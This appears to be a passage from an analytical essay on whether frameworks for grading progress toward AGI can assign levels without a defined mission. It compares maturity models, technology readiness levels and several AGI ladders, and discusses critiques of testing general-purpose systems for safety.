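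An organization at Level 5, the top level, is still changing how it works, so the level is not a finished state. Its definition applies equally to a company that writes banking software and one that writes missile guidance code. Even so, assessors can decide who has reached it. Each level above Level 1 has a list of "key process areas", 18 in all, and each area has goals. Peer reviews belong to Level 3, for example, and defect prevention to Level 5. To reach a level, an organization has to meet all the goals in that level's areas.

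When Paulk and colleagues defined Levels 4 and 5, too few organizations had reached them to generalize from, so the definitions relied partly on analogies with other industries. Mettler cites a finding by Hayes and Zubrow that 73% of the organizations assessed between 1987 and 1994 were at Level 1. The upper levels could still work as criteria because the definitions specified what an assessor should look for.

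A skeptic could reply that the model still depends on a defined product, but each project supplies its own specifications. Every project has a customer, a deadline and a set of requirements. Managing those requirements is one of the key process areas at Level 2, and a firm can't count defects without knowing what its program is supposed to do.

That reply is right, and it limits what the counterexample can prove. The Capability Maturity Model grades the organization that makes the software, not the software itself. Paulk and colleagues say that Level 1 organizations often produce software that works, though it may be late and over budget. A Level 5 firm could presumably deliver a program on schedule that nobody wants. Mettler also reports complaints that the model overemphasizes process at the expense of people's abilities, and that too much formality can hinder innovation.

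### Nolan's moving end state

Richard Nolan's stages of company computing had an end state, but he had to move it. In 1973 he plotted the computing budgets of three firms and saw an S-shaped curve. He used its turning points to divide the growth of computing into four stages: Initiation, Contagion, Control and Integration. Spending would rise rapidly during Contagion, managers would restrict it during Control, and growth would slow markedly at Integration. He wrote that no organization had reached the last stage but some soon would.

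*Evolution and organizational information systems* (King and Kraemer, 1984) traces what he did next. In 1974 he and Gibson called the fourth stage Maturity and said that some organizations had already reached it. In 1977 he suggested two more stages. By 1979 he had acknowledged that computing costs had kept rising rapidly instead of leveling off, which he attributed to new technology and what organizations had learned. Maturity was now the sixth and last stage. A company would reach it when its set of computer applications was "complete", but he didn't specify how to recognize that.

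King and Kraemer called this revision "merely a rewrite of the premises to accommodate a change in the conclusions". Their deeper objection uses a distinction from the social sciences between *evolutionary* models, which explain the mechanism of change without specifying where it leads, and *evolutionist* models, which describe a direction and a destination, with each stage preparing the way for the next. They judged Nolan's model largely evolutionist because he had extended past trends toward an end state without explaining what would make a particular organization reach it.

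Nolan also assumed that organizations have clear goals for their computers and that managers will eventually learn how to meet them. King and Kraemer pointed to research in which departments competed over computing and settled their disagreements only for a while. If the goals keep changing, managers can't agree for long on what the best-run computer department would look like, so they can't say what the final stage is.

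They cited three studies against the model:

- Lucas and Sutton (1977) found that computing budgets in California local governments tended to grow in a straight line, without the S-curve.
- Goldstein and McCririk (1981) studied 273 organizations and could not confirm Nolan's prediction that mature departments would have more formal data administration.
- King and Kraemer's own 1981 study covered 56 cities in ten countries. The cities with the most "mature" policies also had the most problems with computing.

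Two of these studies covered local governments, whereas Nolan had started from companies. King and Kraemer doubted that this difference explained the results. They did not claim to have disproved the model, though, and they found many of its descriptions of the past convincing. *A critique of the stage hypothesis* summarizes seven empirical studies and concludes that together they cast considerable doubt on the hypothesis.

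King and Kraemer could sort their 56 cities by stage, so the stages had some use as categories even though the forecast attached to them had failed. They also saw a more promising idea in the 1974 paper, that maturity could be a temporary balance that lasts until new technology upsets it. An organization could then be at the Maturity stage one year and have to start adjusting again the next. Nolan would have had to give up the idea of a final stage to accept this view.

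### Order, rungs and distance

Ranking things does not require an end point. Mineralogists can rank two stones by seeing which one scratches the other, and a harder stone found later goes above both.

Declaring a rung reached doesn't generally require an end point either. A chess player becomes a grandmaster by reaching a rating of 2500 and achieving certain tournament results, and FIDE can award the title without any view about perfect play. The top rung is an exception only in that its threshold is the end point, which is why a technology needs a mission to reach TRL 9.

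Measuring the distance to the top does require an end point, as well as evenly spaced units. A chess player rated 2300 is 200 points below 2500, but nobody can say how many points below perfect play that is. TRLs have a top, which the mission fixes, but their steps are uneven. An AI company that says its system is more than halfway to the top because it is at level 3 of 5 needs to specify the top and show that the remaining steps are no larger than those already taken.

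## Is a system without a specification untestable?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, argue that nobody can properly test AGI for safety, because nobody has defined what it is for. If they are right, an assessor couldn't call a system safe at any rung of an AGI ladder, even the low ones.

Their 2024 paper in the online journal *First Monday* is mainly about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI, which they trace back to the eugenics movement. The testing argument doesn't depend on that history. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they say that engineers can evaluate systems with specific applications by "standard engineering principles", but can't appropriately test "undefined systems like 'AGI'" for safety. The argument runs roughly as follows:

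1. Engineers test a system for safety by comparing what it does with what it should do, in the conditions where people will use it.
2. They therefore need a defined application, including limits on what people should use the system for.
3. Developers want AGI to do any task in any circumstances, so it has no defined application and no such limits.
4. Engineers therefore can't design appropriate safety tests for AGI.

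Jaiswal (2025), summarizing Gebru and Torres's paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quotes them as calling existing systems built in pursuit of AGI "unscoped and thus unsafe". They want developers to build well-scoped systems instead.

How well the third premise holds depends on the definition of AGI. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which retells the paper, lists four definitions. One of them, "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook and fits the premise exactly. Peter Voss, who says he helped coin the term, means a computer that matches the cognitive abilities of a smart, well-educated human. His definition excludes physical work and gives testers a person to compare the system with. But he doesn't say where the computer will work or how serious its mistakes would be, so the premise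 still applies, though less strongly. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) counts Gebru and Torres among the skeptics who may be treating AGI as a more uniform idea than it is.

The paper's example of an unscoped system is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarize academic papers, solve math problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days, in which users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects including crushed glass. But Galactica is an awkward example for the argument, because its users in effect tested it and didn't need a specification to recognize the nonsense.

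### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a system by checking whether it meets its specification, and validate it by checking whether it meets the need that led someone to order it.

An engineer can verify a star tracker by measuring its pointing error and comparing that with the error its specification permits. Validating it means finding out whether a satellite that uses the tracker can hold its telescope still enough to take sharp pictures. If the specification permits too large an error, the tracker will pass the first check and fail the second. Something similar happened on October 5, 1960, when a US early-warning radar in Greenland signaled a missile attack after picking up echoes from the rising moon. The radar was detecting a real object, but its designers hadn't allowed for the moon.

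Verification can also expose mistakes in the specification. *Offline Runtime Verification of Safety Requirements using CSP* (2020) describes a mathematical model of the safety design for MASCOT 6, a remotely operated robot. While checking the model, the engineers discovered that the design let one component change mode before another had reacted to an unsafe speed, a fault they could find only because someone had written the design down.

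In industries that certify software, the results of both checks go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Towards a Cross-Domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems* (2021) describes the safety case as the basis for certification.

Because "AGI" doesn't refer to a specific job, there is no specification to verify a system against and no user need to validate it against. Testers can only check whether the system surprises people. The blog Marginalia argues that most bugs in ordinary software are also surprises of this kind. The code does something unexpected, and people quickly invent a requirement that it has broken. If a function for finding prime factors stopped working whenever the network was down, most programmers would call that a bug, even if nobody had written that it must work offline.

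The online essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* applies this reasoning to safety. A metal rod can be unsafe because its maker has rated it for a certain load and it might break under a smaller one. Calling a system safe presupposes a standard it could fail to meet, and the essay argues that language models have no such standard.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) nevertheless outlines how developers might produce safety cases for AGI. Koopman's *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025) quotes a British defense standard that ties a safety case to "a given operating environment". Under that definition, DeepMind would first have to choose the environments, and its safety case wouldn't cover any others.

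Koopman, who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles, asks whether the definition is broken. Driverless cars work in changing surroundings that nobody has fully defined, and they meet obstacles and types of vehicle that their designers didn't list. A defined application therefore doesn't guarantee a fully defined environment, so Gebru and Torres distinguish too sharply between the two kinds of system.

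### Khlaaf's operational envelope

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf had already made a similar point in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), arguing that the lack of a defined "operational envelope" has made it "intractable" to evaluate the safety of general AI models, because they have too many possible applications. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and they have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

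Khlaaf's remedy is to borrow the operational design domain from driving automation. For an AI model, it would specify the application, the people who use the model or are affected by it, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the groups that need legal protection from discrimination, and the assets at stake. A company that wanted to use one model in both medicine and finance would assess the risks of each use separately. Khlaaf thinks it would be unproductive to assume that evaluators must first work out how to test a model on every conceivable task.

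She also separates safety from meeting a specification, two things Gebru and Torres tend to conflate in their argument. In one of her examples, a system requirement is that a driverless car must get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force someone traveling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 meters per second squared. A car that cuts off a cyclist to reach its lane meets the first requirement but violates the second.

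Even a complete job description for AGI would not be enough for a safety test, because the tester would also need to know who is nearby and what could happen to them.

A narrow scope doesn't make a machine-learning system easy to certify. Khlaaf points out that a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers can't work out its behavior from the design. Many methods that give them confidence in conventional software don't transfer, and she leaves open how to estimate the probability of a given harm. A chatbot that only books hospital appointments would have a clearly defined scope but still present the same problems. Following Gebru and Torres's advice to build well-scoped systems would remove a large obstacle to testing, but these problems would remain.

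### Tests of "everything"

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects to AGI as a research goal partly because it is vague. When researchers don't specify what they are looking for, nobody can refute their claims, and their tests may not measure what they are supposed to. In one of the paper's examples, researchers presented a model's ability to link specific objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", without considering whether that ability corresponded to human imagination. If an AGI checklist had included "imagination", the model could have been counted as meeting that requirement.

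Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning. They include the variety of tasks a system can do, whether engineers could train it for any task, and whether it can handle data unlike anything in its training. A learning algorithm that engineers could train for any task, but have only trained to sort mail, is general in the second sense but not the first. The paper calls it "generality debt" when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it should do.

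Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues made a related argument in 2021 about benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems on which developers compare models. They likened benchmarks presented as measures of general ability to a museum that Grover visits in a Sesame Street story. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms hold odd categories, including one just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that "holistic" benchmarks tend to be bundles of specific tasks, which don't always match what users want a system to do.

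A test can be informative without covering everything. Pollsters can estimate how millions will vote by questioning a thousand voters because they know roughly who the voters are. There is no comparable list of cognitive tasks to sample from, so a score of 90% on a benchmark can't serve as an estimate that the system can do 90% of all tasks.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider whether a better definition of AGI would solve these problems. They credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, and concede that they can't rule out that such efforts will succeed. They still reject AGI as the field's goal, mainly because they prefer many specific goals to one unifying goal, and because the word attracts hype. These are reasons for researchers to aim at something else, but they have less force against someone who only wants to record how capable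 AI systems have become, since a field can measure its results well even if its goal is poor.

### Failing without a specification

Testers can show that a general system is unsafe without knowing what it is for. An AI agent that wipes the whole disk when asked to tidy one folder has failed by the standards of almost any job. But a tester who finds no such failures can't conclude that the system is safe in general.

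Suppose a tester gives an agent 3,000 bookkeeping tasks, picked at random from a firm's records, and it makes no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were *p*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that serious errors are rarer than that in this firm's bookkeeping. The test doesn't measure how often the agent would make errors in medical advice. The firm still has to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough, which depends on how much an error would harm it.

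Comparing two systems requires much less, since a tester only has to check whether system A makes fewer errors than system B on, say, the same 500 tax returns. The security firm Trail of Bits, which published Khlaaf's paper, advised the US government that audits should test verifiable claims, because accepted benchmarks may be irrelevant to the claim a company is making. A tester can verify the claim about tax returns, but can't verify that A is AGI until somebody supplies the criteria.

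Morris and colleagues hope that shared definitions of AGI will support comparisons between models, risk assessments and clear criteria for regulators. The untestability objection barely affects the comparisons, but it is a serious problem for the other two uses, because a regulator who knows that a model is at level 3 still doesn't know where people will use it or which errors they can tolerate.

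Research can also reduce risk without leading to a certificate. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering would exclude some projects that belong in the field.

### Steel rods and electronic components

Manufacturers sell many products without knowing what buyers will do with them. A steelmaker can rate a rod for a certain load, and the engineer who puts it in a bridge then tests or calculates whether the bridge will stand. Electronic components come with datasheets that list the voltages and temperatures they can withstand. Gebru told Angwin, in an interview for the news site The Markup, that she had based her paper *Datasheets for Datasets* on her experience as a circuit designer. AI developers could similarly test a model against a general specification, and each bank or hospital could test it again for its own purpose.

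This is a good answer to the claim that general-purpose systems are untestable in principle, and it is close to what Khlaaf recommends. But the first stage works much better for rods than for AI models. An engineer can predict how a steel rod will behave in a bridge or a crane from a few measured properties of the steel, but no comparably short list of properties predicts how a language model will perform in a bank or a hospital.

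Khlaaf's distinction between hardware and software failures helps explain why. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates that engineers can measure and reuse. Software failures are systematic, so the same conditions tend to produce the same failure. Suppose a model misreads 1% of contracts in English and 20% of those in Amharic. A firm with only English contracts will see an error rate of 1%, while one that handles equal numbers in each language will see 10.5%. A single error rate on the model's datasheet would therefore mislead at least one of the firms.

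The second stage gives a verdict on one use, such as checking invoices at a particular bank. Even hundreds of these verdicts would not show that the system is AGI unless someone had first decided which uses count.

### Examining people

Schools and universities examine people for broad ability without knowing what jobs they will do. A school-leaving certificate is useful even to employers the examiners have never heard of. Perhaps AI systems can be tested the same way.

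Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarizes an article in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues defend a view of this kind. They think current AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They accept that general intelligence has no "bright line" test and that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary", but point out that people recognize clear cases without one.

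People can still declare a rung reached when its threshold is arbitrary. A pass mark of 60% is arbitrary, but it settles who has passed because the examiners fixed it before the exam. Recognizing clear cases is less useful, because people who have to agree on whether a system has reached a rung will mostly argue about unclear ones.

The comparison with exams is limited because a pass is weaker evidence of how an AI system will do on untested tasks than of how a person will. Researchers have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that their scores help predict how they will do in later education. Employers can rely on these patterns in people, but an AI system may have a very different mix of strengths and weaknesses. It could get top marks in a law exam and then fail to notice that a contract has a page missing, a mistake hardly any law graduate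 would make.

Exams also don't certify that a person is safe to work alone. A newly qualified doctor has passed years of them and still spends years treating patients under supervision. The developers of an AGI ladder could publish their tasks and pass mark in advance, as exam boards do. A system that passed would reach the rung, but a hospital would still have to find out whether it could safely prescribe drugs.

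## How do the AGI ladders assign a rung without a mission?

AGI ladders use human performance as the standard. An AI system has to do better than a stated share of people, whereas a star tracker has to be accurate enough for a particular telescope. SAE International similarly used "a typically skilled human driver" to set the limits of Level 5, but the AGI ladders depend on human comparisons at every rung.

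### How Levels of AGI grades a system

Morris and colleagues grade performance, which is how well a system does a task, separately from generality, which is the range of tasks it can do that well. They measure performance mostly in percentiles, so a system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the people it is compared with.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
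|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and other chatbots of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | The grammar checker Grammarly | Not yet achieved |
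| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The chess computer Deep Blue | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Not yet achieved |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill being tested. A tester would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, so the comparison group changes with the task.

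To place a general system on the ladder, a tester would have to:

1. choose a set of cognitive tasks;
2. measure how well skilled adults do each one;
3. find the system's level on each task;
4. give the system the highest level that it reaches on most of them.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues informally rated the leading chatbots level 1 overall. They judged the chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They call such ratings approximate because there is no standard set of tasks to base them on, and they want developers to publish each model's full mix of levels across tasks.

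The last column is out of date as evidence about today's systems. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update still rates AI as Emerging rather than Competent, but its example chatbots are from 2023. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Google DeepMind described AGI as close in September 2026, so the company presumably didn't think it had arrived.

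Narrow systems have reached every level, while general systems have reached only the first. This is partly because narrow tasks are easier to master, but they are also easier to grade. A narrow system has a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", so a tester can have a chess program play grandmasters and count the wins. To grade a general system, the tester first has to decide which tasks to count.

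Even on a single task, it is easy to lose track of the comparison group. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert (level 3) because it makes better images than most people can draw. But level 3 requires beating 90% of *skilled* adults, such as illustrators, who draw better than most people.

### People in place of a mission

A reference group mainly replaces the part of a mission specification that states how well a system must perform. It also gives testers a rough idea of what to test (things that people do), but it doesn't specify the conditions or the consequences of a mistake.

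The choice of comparison group can move a system several rungs. Suppose a program translates Portuguese contracts into English better than 150 of 200 professional translators. It is at the 75th percentile of skilled adults, which makes it Competent. If the same translations were compared with those of 200 adults picked at random in Chicago, only one of whom translated better, the program would be above the 99th percentile. That would make it Exceptional if the ladder allowed that comparison.

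A percentile also doesn't show whether a system is good enough for a job. A hospital might require no more than one wrong dose in 10,000. A system that outperforms 90% of pharmacists could meet that requirement or miss it, depending on how often pharmacists make mistakes.

Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools, and think the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a driverless car is safe enough, for example, they might prefer to compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is the realistic alternative. This is sensible, but the standard then rises whenever the tools improve. A system could lose its rung without getting worse, much as a star tracker can lose its TRL when a new mission requires more of it.

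Morris and colleagues also require weaker evidence than NASA does. One of their principles is to focus on "potential, not deployment", so that legal or social obstacles don't affect the grade. A system that demonstrates the required abilities has reached the level even if nobody uses it. That demonstration would not be enough for TRL 9. A system's level in use can also be lower than the level it demonstrates. They suggest that DALL-E 2, an Expert system in theory, may be only Competent for most users, because writing good prompts for it is hard.

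### The missing task list

Since Levels of AGI describes a path and not a single endpoint, each level is supposed to come with its own benchmarks, its own risks and its own changes in how people work with AI. But Morris and colleagues don't supply the benchmarks. They leave three questions unanswered:

- Which tasks count toward generality?
- What share of them must a system master?
- Are some tasks compulsory, such as learning a new skill?

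"Levels of AGI" says a good benchmark would cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, creativity and learning, and would test whether a system asks for help at the right times. The paper recommends tasks that people value in real life, even when a computer can't score the answers.

Nobody can list everything a general system might be able to do, so "Levels of AGI" proposes a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks by an agreed method. This would make it harder for developers to train a system just to pass the test. Each grade would also need a date, because a system that was Competent on one year's tasks might not be Competent on the next year's.

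"Levels of AGI" gives three different rules for the share of tasks a system must pass. It says that a rating requires "most" tasks, that a system passing "the majority" of the benchmark can be assumed to have the rating, and that the eventual figure will be very high but probably not 100%. The choice of rule can change the rung a system gets.

Morris and colleagues have a simpler test for refusing a rung, which only requires testers to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. If a system drafts excellent contracts but can't tell the time from a picture of a clock, that failure counts against giving it the rung, and more good contracts wouldn't prove that it deserves it. If testers keep looking and find only very unusual failures, Morris and colleagues would treat the system as having reached the level for practical purposes.

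This asymmetry is useful because a critic doesn't need a complete list of tasks to dispute a claim. But a pass mark below 100% lets a system fail some tasks. The two rules are compatible only if the permitted failures are all on unusual tasks, and then someone has to decide which tasks are ordinary.

Someone also has to decide what "adequately" means, including how consistent a model must be. *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability* (Levytam, 2026) describes a test that Google DeepMind released in November 2026 to check whether models answer simple questions consistently when a tester repeats them or changes them slightly. Suppose a model reads a clock correctly nine times out of ten. People make mistakes with clocks too, though probably less often than that. Levels of AGI has no rule for deciding whether such a model can tell the time.

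According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticize Morris and colleagues for making generality a choice between "narrow" and "general", and propose five levels of generality instead. An agent at the fifth level can do the whole range of human cognitive tasks in every domain. Their scale could separate a system that does half of all office work from one that does only bookkeeping, but it would still need a list of tasks.

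### A separate ladder for use

Morris and colleagues account for how a system is used in a second ladder, the Levels of Autonomy. At level 0 people work without AI. From level 1 to level 5 the AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally an independent agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but people still choose how much autonomy to give them. A learner driver, for instance, may need a car with no automation even when fully driverless cars are widely available.

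"Levels of AGI" says that risk depends heavily on the interface, the task, the situation and the user. A mission specification contains much the same details, but a rung on the paper's main ladder leaves them out. Two companies could therefore face very different risks from the same Expert system if one used it to suggest wording for letters and the other let it send payments without asking anyone.

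### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a paper whose authors include Morris and Legg, propose to test ten mental faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
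- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

The list of faculties partly determines which tasks count. Each faculty needs several tests that vary in format and difficulty. The tests should be held out, meaning developers can't see them beforehand and train a system on the answers. An independent third party should check the tests and the results.

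A large sample of people then takes the same tests, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want this sample to represent adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high school. The tester works out what percentage of the sample the system beats in each of the ten faculties, which gives a profile of ten positions instead of one grade.

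The reference group has therefore changed from skilled adults to adults with a general education. For the contract translator, that is close to switching the comparison from professional translators to people in Chicago. Todd argues for the older comparison because employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random. But the new group suits many of the new tests. Paying attention isn't an occupation, for example, so it would be hard to say who the "skilled adults" are. The new group suits specialized knowledge less well, because the framework counts legal and medical knowledge as parts of memory, and a system could beat most high school graduates at both without knowing enough to advise a client or treat a patient.

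Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median in at least one of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten will probably do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample contains the full range of human ability.

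They considered requiring the system to match the best person in the sample, but rejected this because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. In a sample of 1,000 people, the 99th percentile depends on about ten of them, while the maximum depends on one. If that person were ill on the day, the standard would drop.

The framework has no pass mark for AGI, but testers can still use it to rule a system out. Burnell and colleagues say that a system behind people in any one of the ten faculties clearly doesn't match the generality of human intelligence. They don't specify how to combine several tests into one score for a faculty, though. A tester could average the results or use a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question, and the two methods might put a system on different sides of the median.

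Tools also complicate testing. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what users get. But if the system looks up the date of a battle online, a question meant to test its memory of history tests its ability to search instead. They recommend at least giving the people in the sample the same tools.

They warn that none of this replaces testing a system in the job it will do, so a company that wants AI to handle insurance claims still has to test it on insurance claims. If it fails, the profile might help explain why, for example by showing that it plans badly, but researchers haven't yet established how strongly each faculty affects performance in real work.

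The paper applies the framework only to hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks insufficient, partly because many are public. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google DeepMind has also worked on describing uneven abilities directly. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes profiles and measures of how far a model's strengths and weaknesses diverge.

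### A 100% mark for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI a single score, where 100% means AGI. It defines AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It identifies those abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores tend to rise and fall together. It divides intelligence into ten areas, each worth ten points.

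| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for long-term storage mean that neither model could, for example, remember a film a user had shown it the weekend before. Developers get around this by giving a model a long record to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and don't treat them as real memory. They take the same view of online search, which they say can mask a model's unreliable recall. They are stricter than Burnell and colleagues, who would grade the model and its search tool together.

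These are still the only two models that Hendrycks and colleagues list on the project's website. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that some proposed dimensions of general intelligence had not yet been tested directly on GPT-6 Astra. The 57% score dates from 2025 and doesn't estimate how close AI is now.

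It would also be a mistake to project the rise from GPT-4's 27% to GPT-5's 57% forward, because the score has a defined top but its points aren't equal steps. GPT-5 was 43 points short of 100%, and 23 of those points were in long-term storage, retrieval and speed, where it scored no higher than GPT-4. The next 30 points might come quickly if someone solved long-term memory, or slowly if nobody did.

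Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten scores equally to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. Reynolds (2025) objects in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system can earn nine points for speed even if it cannot retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still suffer from "amnesia", so they recommend publishing the ten scores separately.

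The "well-educated adult" standard is also more demanding than it sounds. A score of 100% requires mastering everything on the list, which many well-educated adults haven't done. Calculus is worth two points and rhythm one, so a historian who never learned calculus and can't clap in time would score 97% at most.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates the one by Hendrycks and colleagues highly for specifying its reference group. It finds that the systems tested in 2025 don't pass, since the definition requires parity across the whole profile. Burnell and colleagues, however, list the same work among efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. Both assessments are fair, because the imagined adult is fairly specific but graders don't have to test real adults alongside the system. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different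 graders to produce different scores and leave readers to decide whose judgment is reasonable.

### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments on policy, uses nine ladders. They cover language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each has five levels, from very limited ability to "full human equivalence". More than 50 outside experts helped develop them over five years.

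The OECD released a beta version of its AI capability levels in June 2025. It defines each level with a description of what AI can do, rather than with a percentile as Google DeepMind does. A system is at a level if it can do the kinds of things described there accurately and consistently. The OECD's experts rate AI by comparing the descriptions with the available test results.

In that version, which is still open to revision, AI ranged from level 2 to level 3. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* reports that models such as GPT-4o got a 3 for language, while robotic intelligence and manipulation got a 2. The language models did not score higher because they make up facts and have a limited ability to keep learning.

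These ratings also predate the current models, and the OECD has said it will release a full version once it has a systematic way to update them. The upper levels will be the hardest to assign because, as the OECD acknowledges, adequate tests for them are often lacking. "Full human equivalence" also leaves room for argument about whose ability counts, since in creativity it could mean matching an ordinary adult or a great composer.

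### What each design settles

| Design | Which people? | Which tasks? | When has a system reached the mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Adults with the relevant skill | Left open, with new ones added over time | When it passes a very high but unspecified share |
| Burnell and colleagues | A sample of adults with upper secondary education | Tests of ten faculties, many still to be built | No mark for AGI, but a weakness in any faculty counts against it |
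| Hendrycks and colleagues | An imagined, highly proficient adult | A specified list in ten areas | At 100% |
| OECD | People across the range of abilities used at work | Descriptions of nine abilities | When experts judge that the evidence fits the top description |

Hendrycks and colleagues answer all three questions that Morris and colleagues left open. They list the tasks, and because AGI requires a score of 100%, a system must pass all of them and every one is compulsory. The disputed weights therefore affect only the scores of systems that haven't reached AGI. This rule is very strict. A system that could do everything except keep a beat would not be AGI. Morris and colleagues expected to tolerate some failures, since individual people also fail some tasks.

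Burnell and colleagues have the best method for comparing systems with people, because they would test both on the same tasks. They avoid having to decide how much weight each faculty should get by not combining the faculties into a single score. But a government that wanted a law to apply once AI reached human level would have to choose its own threshold.

The OECD comes closest to restoring a mission. In a 2026 paper, it maps its scales to occupations to estimate how exposed each job is to AI. Suppose a call center needs level 4 in language and level 3 in social interaction. An AI at level 3 in both would fall short in language, so the call center's manager would know to wait for one that reaches level 4. The manager would still have to decide how many calls the system may mishandle.

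## Does the rung depend on which tasks are counted?

The developers of a ladder for general systems have no job like the call center's to refer to, so they have to decide which tasks count and how many a system must pass. If a system is much better at some tasks than at others, that decision can move it two rungs.

### Two systems and five kinds of task

Suppose testers compare two AI systems with skilled adults on five families of tasks:

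| Task family | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99th percentile | 70th percentile |
| Writing | 99th | 70th |
| Programming | 95th | 70th |
| Planning | 60th | 70th |
| Reading diagrams | 30th | 70th |

On the ladder of Morris and colleagues, the 50th percentile is Competent, the 90th is Expert, and a general system's level is the highest that it reaches on "most" tasks. With five families, "most" could mean any of these:

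| Families a system must pass | System A | System B | Which is higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | Expert | Competent | A |
| Four of five | Competent | Competent | Neither |
| All five | Below Competent | Competent | B |

B is Competent under every rule, while A can be above it, level with it or below it, although neither system has changed.

The testers can also change A's rung without changing the pass rule, by splitting one task family into several. Suppose a system must pass more than half of the families, which makes A an Expert. If the testers split reading diagrams into charts, maps and wiring plans, and A is at the 30th percentile on each, it reaches the 90th percentile on only three of seven families and drops to Competent. If they instead split mathematics into algebra, geometry and statistics, A is at the 99th percentile on four of seven families and rises to Exceptional.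 B stays Competent throughout.

Averaging the percentiles would put A ahead, at 76.6 against 70. But an average lets A's mathematics make up for its trouble with diagrams, and whether that is reasonable depends on the job. A publisher who needs worked answers for an algebra book would choose A, while an electrical contractor who wants wiring plans checked would choose B, however good A is at algebra. A mission specification likewise determines how much weight each task gets.

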